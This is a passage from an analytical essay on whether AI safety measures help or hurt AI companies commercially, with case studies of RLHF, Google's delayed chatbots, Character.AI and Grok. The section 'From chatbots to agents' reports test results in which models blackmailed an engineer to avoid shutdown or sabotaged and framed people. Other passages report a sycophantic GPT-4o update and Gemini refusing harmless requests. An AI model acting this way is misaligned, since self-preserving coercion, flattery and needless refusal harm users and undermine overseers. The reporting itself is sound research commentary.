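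Anthropic soon found that the tax depends on the size of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Small models got worse at a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when they had to answer without examples, and did about as well as before when the prompt included some. The researchers called this an "alignment bonus". The comparison between sizes calls for some caution, because the human feedback came from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited large models better than small ones. RLHF also made large models slightly better at programming, although the training data contained hardly any code. A well-chosen prompt improved the original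 model's programming slightly more than RLHF did.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the alignment techniques that InstructGPT pioneered became a core part of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review*. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

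### The dispute over RLHF and the AI race

If RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success, it may also have made AI more dangerous by drawing money and competitors into the field. Some alignment researchers think this harm outweighs the benefit, and Christiano wrote his essay to answer them. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

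Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush. He preferred that the first training run for a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily have less room to accelerate suddenly. Other critics worried that RLHF hides problems by training a model not to do things that look bad. He replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

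One critic in the comments found the claim about the bottom line hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. They thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the free, easy chat window and to improvements in the underlying model, which few people had noticed before.

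Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating highly rated answers. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two, though other commenters pointed out that their underlying data might also have differed. The critic's best example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was hostile to some users. The critic called it "economically unviable" and blamed the lack of RLHF, but that explanation relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

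OpenAI's experiment gives the critic some support. About 73% of the time, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to an equally large model trained only on demonstrations, which is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. The result doesn't show how many users ChatGPT would have lost with the weaker training, since people may prefer one answer and still be happy to use a product that gives the other.

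Both were working from rough guesses, and they were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of that size. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the extra money would do more damage than the percentage implied, perhaps three to five times as much, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI.

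This dispute complicates the use of RLHF as proof that safety work is profitable. If the critic is right, RLHF was worth billions to OpenAI but also intensified competition, which is a danger in the previous section's economic models. If Christiano is right, RLHF did little harm because it added little to revenue, and ChatGPT is weaker evidence that safety work makes money.

### Help for the user and harm to others

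InstructGPT's improvements mostly benefited the user. During training, OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, because it had put off the difficult questions about when a model should refuse. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. In most cases, InstructGPT did what the user asked even if the result could hurt someone. When a prompt told it to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

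Bai and colleagues also trained their models to be harmless. One group of raters chose the more helpful of two answers. Another group tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful answer, so the two aims conflict. Training on both kinds of data produced an assistant that was very helpful and much harder to provoke than one trained for helpfulness alone.

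The conflict was milder in large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest. These figures measure how well a reward model predicts raters' choices, not what customers would pay, but they suggest that the commercial cost of harmlessness training can be small. They don't show that harmlessness training adds commercial value, because the "alignment bonus" is a gain over a raw model, not over one trained only to be helpful.

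### Benchmarks that measure capability

To show that its models are getting safer, a company usually reports benchmark scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with a model's general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

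A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical. The researchers arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
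| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore look much like two more capability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues give a real example, in which Google DeepMind reported results from one part of a bias test as a safety measure. The questions in that part have clear answers, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's creators had included these questions only for comparison with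 ambiguous ones, where bias is more likely to show.

The InstructGPT results hold despite this criticism. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Both models had the same design and original training, so the improvement came from the extra training, not from a larger model. Truthfulness still matters if it correlates highly with capability, but the correlation means that companies will probably improve it anyway as they compete to build more capable models.

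The problems measured by the benchmarks at the bottom of the table are more worrying because ordinary progress makes them worse. Knowledge of biology makes a model more useful to a student, but also to someone planning an attack, which would harm people who aren't the company's customers. Sycophancy harms users, but they may like it. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered people too much. A company that trains its models on human approval can't count on raters or customers to object when a model agrees with them.

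### From chatbots to agents

RLHF made chatbots safer to talk to, but AI companies now also sell agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional tests, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which was nearly all RLHF on chat conversations without tool use. They think that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

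Kutasov and colleagues, including Leike, now at Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI in similar situations turning down a chance to behave unethically. Its average rate of bad behaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

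Training on examples in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better still, even though the AI itself had no chance to misbehave in them. It matched the test results of training on situations resembling the tests, with 1/28 as much training, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

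Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say the methods may work less well as models become more capable. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most existing models "pretty well aligned". But Kutasov and colleagues concede that Anthropic's checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

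Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop its models from blackmailing people, since the victim would probably work for the customer. But a model can do well on a test because it was trained on similar situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A buyer who compared the two on the blackmail test alone would have seen almost no difference.

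## Google's decision to hold back its chatbots

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had been working on chatbots for years. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. But Google had not released its chatbots to the public, partly because of concerns about safety, and a much smaller company took the lead. This is the main example for the view that caution makes a company lose its market.

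### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on public conversations from social media. Google had crowd workers chat with Meena and several other chatbots and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. As a reply to "I love tennis", for example, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit almost any remark. Meena's average across the two percentages was 79%, compared with 86% for people, and the other chatbots scored far lower.

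These scores did not measure whether a reply was offensive or biased. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a public demo because it still had to deal with safety and bias. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Meena's developers wanted to release it at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with its model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

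Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demo. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

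Pichai personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay, without promising to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI for the opposite reason, so a company can lose valuable researchers by being either too cautious or not cautious enough.

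Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom it fired that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his claims caused controversy inside Google. Google did present a public version, called AI Test Kitchen, at its conference that month.

After ChatGPT's success, an employee asked at a staff meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while, Entrepreneur reports. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Pichai also defended the slower approach, and Gizmodo reports that both men feared a hasty release would damage Google's reputation.

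### What Google was afraid of

False answers were the most obvious reputational risk for a search company, because people use Google expecting to find reliable information. Google Research's *LaMDA* (January 2022) acknowledged that language models often produce plausible statements that contradict known facts. Some tools built on LaMDA's technology recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Google had a commercial reason to prevent this kind of harm to its customers.

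Google's staff also worried about offensive output. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Google trained LaMDA to avoid slurs, gore and profanity, but described its method of measuring safety as "very early work". In an April 2026 podcast interview covered by PPC Land, Pichai said the internal version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic". Google had also had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, who said the company fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

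Google also had commercial reasons to delay a chatbot, even a perfectly safe one. Alphabet, its parent company, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, and Fox Business reports that executives worried about how a public demo might affect that business. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to visit other websites, which could worsen Google's long-running disputes with publishers. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, estimated that an exchange with a chatbot cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search, according to The Japan Times (2023).

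There is much less evidence that Google feared severe harm. In its 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*, Google warned that people could misuse even a carefully trained model, and listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information among the risks. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks". But the reported arguments inside the company were about fairness, accuracy and embarrassment, not cyberattacks or weapons.

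Safety, in the broad sense that includes offensive and misleading answers, was therefore a real part of the decision, especially in 2020, but it probably didn't determine how long Google waited. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, although the problem of false answers remained. Pichai admitted in an April 2023 television interview, quoted by Murray (2023), that nobody in the field had solved it. Google explained that it often reassesses when to release a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

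This change of policy can be defended, because once anyone could use ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA private protected fewer people, and the public had become more used to chatbots that make mistakes. Pichai also said at a conference in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later if OpenAI hadn't gone first, as NDTV reports. His claim is hard to check, and executives had turned down the chatbot's developers several times before ChatGPT's launch.

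In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". That sounds more like fear of embarrassment than fear of danger. He also said that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough and had spent too little on computing power to develop it. Caution was therefore not the only reason Google lost its lead.

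### Galactica and the cost of being well known

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Facebook's owner, Meta, released Galactica, a language model whose reception showed why a large company might be nervous. Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopaedia articles. Galactica produced convincing falsehoods and some offensive text. Meta took down the public demo on 17 November 2022, after three days, as VentureBeat recounts. ChatGPT also made things up but became a huge success.

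Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the difference was who had released the models. In a tweet quoted in Futurism's *It's nothing revolutionary*, he wrote that established companies have "less to gain & more to lose than cash-hungry startups" from releasing flawed demos. A start-up has few customers to disappoint, and a successful demo can bring it the investment it needs to survive. Google already had money, and a chatbot that gave bad answers under its name might make people doubt its search results.

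LeCun was defending his employer, and the two products differed in other ways. Meta had offered Galactica for scientific work, where invented facts are especially harmful. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*, thought ChatGPT had reached a threshold of reliability that Meta's models had not. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had released a few months before Galactica, was sometimes incoherent or offensive. OpenAI may have succeeded as much because its product was better as because the public expected less of it.

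Withdrawing Galactica stopped casual users from posting embarrassing examples but did little to prevent deliberate misuse. The Conversation pointed out that Meta had disabled the demo but left the model's code available to everyone. Somebody who wanted to mass-produce fake science could still do so.

### Bard's hurried launch

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Reuters (2023) spotted a mistake in Google's advertisement, in which Bard misidentified the telescope that took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9%, which took about $100 billion off the company's value.

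This loss is often cited as the cost of a chatbot's mistake, as in Olson's (2023) *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. But Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mention a disappointing company event and investors' fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The loss supports caution if investors were punishing Google for carelessness, but it supports launching sooner if they thought Google was losing to Microsoft.

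The second explanation probably accounts for more of the loss. One wrong fact about a telescope would hardly change Alphabet's future profits, but signs that Google had fallen behind in its main business could. Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, and Microsoft soon had to limit the length of conversations with Sydney, its Bing chatbot.

Employees were unhappy as well. Mollman (2023) describes a meeting in early March at which staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans after a "demoralizing" demonstration. More serious complaints became public in April, when Bloomberg reported on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google had asked its staff to test Bard shortly before opening it to the public in March. One tester called it "a pathological liar", according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees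 Say* (2023). Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. 9to5Google quotes another employee's message: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

In 2020 Google kept its chatbot Meena from the public over safety and fairness concerns. Three years later it released Bard despite warnings that the chatbot's advice, including on landing a plane and diving, could lead to physical injury. Few people learn to land a plane from a chatbot, but bad diving advice could plausibly kill someone. Between the two decisions, competition had changed more than the technology's accuracy. Google did add a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

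### Gemini's pictures of people

Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024. That month, users found that its image generator put people of colour in scenes where this was historically inaccurate, such as pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers. Google paused the tool's generation of images of people on 22 February. It explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

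Fortune (2024) reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign. Brin said that Google didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended this. He added that any company's text model would produce strange output if people tested it thoroughly enough.

Google began to restore the feature in late August 2024, after a pause of about six months, starting with paying customers. Work meant to prevent one kind of offensive output had produced another and made the product worse. The pictures were unlikely to injure anyone, yet Google withdrew the feature within weeks of launching it, whereas it had launched Bard despite warnings about the chatbot's diving advice. Reputational caution explains the difference better than a judgment about which failure was more dangerous, since the pictures had caused a public scandal and the diving advice was, at first,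 known only inside the company.

### Launches delayed by European rules

Regulators can also force a company to delay a launch. Bard opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but in June Google had to postpone its European Union launch because regulators had concerns about privacy, according to Fortune (2023). The relevant law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies use personal information. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, almost four months after its American launch.

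Meta waited longer in another dispute over personal data. In June 2024 it postponed bringing its assistant, Meta AI, to the EU after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025, about nine months later.

Apple gave a different reason for delaying Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in the EU. It said in June 2024 that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its systems to other companies' products in ways that weakened privacy and security. American iPhone users got the first features in October 2024, while those in the EU waited until the end of March 2025.

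The three companies delayed their launches because of disputes with regulators about privacy or competition, not because of rules about dangerous AI. The EU's AI Act did not come into force until August 2024. These cases are good evidence that regulation can postpone a launch by several months, but they provide little evidence about the cost of safety rules. Privacy checks protect users, but they would not have stopped Bard from inventing facts or giving bad diving advice.

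### How long the delay hurt Google

Google had a public chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release, but catching up took much longer. Fortune (2024) reports that in December 2024, Pichai told employees that the Gemini app still had to "close the gap" and establish a leading position. He has since said that Gemini 2.5, released in spring 2025, was the model that persuaded people outside the company that Google was at the frontier. By that measure, Google took almost two and a half years from ChatGPT's release to recover.

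Investors took a little longer to regain confidence in Google. Pichai recalls that in spring and summer 2025 the common view was that "Search is cooked". By November an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) was calling Google a sleeping giant that was "now fully awake". Alphabet was worth $3.9 trillion in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The $100 billion it lost over Bard is less than 3% of that. In late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest public models.

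The feared collapse of Google's main business hasn't happened. Alphabet's revenue in the last three months of 2025 was $113.8 billion, about 40% of its revenue for all of 2022. More than 1.5 billion people use the AI summaries that Google added to its search results in 2024. This recovery doesn't show whether an earlier launch would have made the company richer still or led to a failure like Microsoft's Tay.

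Google could recover from its late start because it had advantages few competitors share. Brin points to its long history of research, its data centres and the AI chips it had been designing for about 12 years. Search advertising kept bringing in money while it caught up, and its yearly capital spending has risen from $30 billion to a planned $175–185 billion in 2026. A start-up that fell two and a half years behind would probably have run out of money.

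By holding back a chatbot to protect its search business, Google also gave Microsoft, one of its oldest rivals, a reason to fund a new competitor. ChatGPT's success helped OpenAI attract a further investment from Microsoft in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. Google's later recovery did not reverse this effect.

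## Character.AI and Grok: companies that launched with fewer safeguards

Character.AI and xAI provide mixed evidence on whether the market punishes companies that neglect safety. Character.AI, the start-up founded by the developers of Google's unreleased chatbot, went bankrupt in October 2026 after families sued it over the deaths of teenage users. xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made sexualised pictures of real women, but xAI later became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which made a record stock market listing in June 2026.

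### The chatbot that Google would not release

Noam Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He and Daniel De Freitas opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched. Users could have a chatbot play a film hero, a historical figure or an invented friend, and talk to it for as long as they liked.

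Character.AI was very popular. According to Expansión's *Character.ai, del éxito financiero a ser la primera empresa de IA* (2026), the company said users had sent more than 2 billion messages in five months and spent over two hours a day talking to its characters. In March 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. Sarah Wang of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz praised its "magical data feedback loop", in which users' conversations would improve the model and attract more users. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, the service had 20 million monthly users in August 2025, most of them in their twenties or younger. Users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, almost as long as people spent on YouTube.

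In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired back both founders and many of the researchers. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) puts the licence fee at $2 billion and says it helped buy out early investors. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* puts the whole deal at $2.7 billion. Investors had put about $193 million into Character.AI, less than a tenth of even the lower figure. The two companies had considered an outright purchase but thought regulators would probably block it, so Character.AI kept its users and the cost of serving them.

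The founders and early investors profited greatly from launching the kind of product that Google had refused to launch. The first lawsuit over a user's death came two months after the deal.

### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had felt he was in love with a Character.AI chatbot named after a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, filed that October. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports her allegation that Character.AI neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but the judge refused. According to Wisner Baum, a law firm that seeks clients with similar claims, the ruling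 allowed claims under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for defective products.

Other parents came forward. One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that her son had developed paranoia and daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She said she later found that Character.AI's chatbots had been exposing him to sexual exploitation for months.

The usual commercial reason to protect users, that they may leave if they are harmed, was weak at Character.AI. A teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot uses it more, and that extra use makes the company's figures look better to investors. Parents had reason to complain, though they often didn't know what their children were doing in the app. They could sue the company, but they couldn't switch to a competitor because they weren't the ones using the product.

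In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on confidential terms. The same month Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm caused by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* also names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants. Pennsylvania sued in May, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the New York attorney general's office tested accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The company disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices.

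By then Character.AI had added protections. It gave under-18s a separate model, warned users against excessive use, and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* called the ban "a step in the right direction", but said chatbot developers still had to take responsibility for what they had done.

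The ban may have cost the company money. In August 2025 it expected to reach $50 million in annualised revenue, or about $4.2 million a month, by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Its revenue in December, the first full month of the ban, was $2.8 million. Monthly users also fell, from 20 million in 2025 to about 12 million by the time of the bankruptcy. But the company was also showing more advertisements and limiting how much people could use the service, so some adults probably left too.

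### What sank the company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a passage of the filing quoted by Expansión, the company said that AI entertainment had proved expensive to develop and expand, and that these costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that the company had struggled to make a profit from the start, according to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026). In his public statement, quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), he listed legal problems first, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

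The accounts support what he told the court. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month:

$$\frac{56.1 + 19.7}{8} \approx 9.5$$

Character.AI's best month for revenue was August, when it took in $5.3 million. Computing and staff alone therefore cost at least $4 million a month more than the company earned. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026) puts August revenue at 44 cents per user and computing costs at 58 cents. At those rates, more users would have increased the loss.

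The company's total losses were larger, at $8 million to $9 million a month. Roughly $4 million to $5 million of that came from its other expenses, including lawyers and settlements. Legal expenses therefore explain at most about half the loss, and probably less.

This arithmetic may understate the lawsuits' effect, because young technology companies often lose money for years and survive as long as somebody funds them. Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding by August 2025. It later approached 28 possible funders and received one offer, which proved unworkable. An investor might have tolerated the losses of a fast-growing company, but lawsuits over children's deaths add a cost that nobody can estimate. The funders' reasons aren't known, and the revenue figures alone could have put them off.

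The loss of the founders also mattered because the company then stopped building its own models and adapted free ones such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek. This helped cut its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about $7 million in 2026. But it also ended Wang's feedback loop, which investors had paid for and which requires a company to train its own model. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* argues that by 2026 most people could create a similar character with any leading chatbot, so Character.AI had nothing that competitors lacked.

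Character.AI would probably have needed rescuing even if nobody had sued it. The lawsuits made a rescue less likely and added legal costs it couldn't afford. The company is therefore a poor example of customers or investors punishing neglect of safety, and a better example of lawsuits adding to an already failing company's troubles.

### The sale of the chats

Users' conversations were among the most valuable things Character.AI had left. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in cash for the platform and its data. The bidder was formed on 13 November 2026, one day before Character.AI chose it. According to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026), the buyer would receive information from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. This information included private chats about suicidal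 thoughts and eating disorders, and the risk ratings Character.AI had given to accounts it had flagged.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale. They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data, and that the contract did not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests. If the court allowed the sale, they wanted children's conversations and other sensitive data excluded.

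In early December the same bidder won the auction with a higher offer. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that non-cash items bring the total to $32 million and that the venture fund Octave backs the buyer. The deal excludes under-18s' accounts and data. A hearing on whether to approve the sale is due to begin on 7 December.

The price is about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation. Disney offered another $20 million to license some of the technology, including safety systems, but seems to value the staff far more highly. It has offered jobs to 66 of them at a combined $60 million a year, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). Disney had earlier ordered Character.AI to remove chatbots that imitated Disney characters.

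Bankruptcy also limits what victims can recover. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, Character.AI hopes to use the process to settle all the claims against it together. It listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million, with liabilities in the same range. Connecticut's attorney general called the sale "yet another guise to eviscerate legal liability". The people who sold their stakes in 2024 were paid before any of this happened, and Kentucky's decision to sue the founders personally is one attempt to reach that money.

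### Grok's scandals

xAI marketed Grok from the beginning as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. In early July 2025 the company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised.

On 14 July, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced cheap access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI. Wired reported that officials had dropped Grok because of the posts. In September the agency signed an agreement with xAI at 42 cents per government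 organisation for 18 months. The posts had apparently delayed the deal by less than two months, and it brought in almost no direct revenue.

The second scandal did far more harm to individuals. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexualised poses or with few clothes. X displayed many of the results publicly. Weeks earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies, including xAI and Character.AI. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists their requests, including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026.

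On that day California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images. He had opened an investigation a few days earlier, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened their own investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which British ministers condemned as turning the abuse into a premium service. It then said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

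Investors and the Pentagon continued to do business with xAI. The company announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion. On 12 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks. In February SpaceX bought xAI, valuing it at $250 billion, and went public four months later.

The broadest legal response came in December 2026, when the European Commission announced that a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, had begun to apply. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

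### Why one company failed and the other grew

The biggest difference was money. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was using up about $1 billion a month, more than a hundred times Character.AI's monthly losses in 2026. xAI survived because Musk could keep raising money for it, and later because it belonged to SpaceX, which also launched rockets and sold satellite internet. SpaceX's listing shows that the scandals mattered too little to the business as a whole to put investors off. It doesn't show that they approved of Grok's behaviour, since most of them would probably have bought shares for the rockets and satellites anyway. Character.AI's chatbots were its entire business, so it had no other income to pay its lawyers or reassure a lender.

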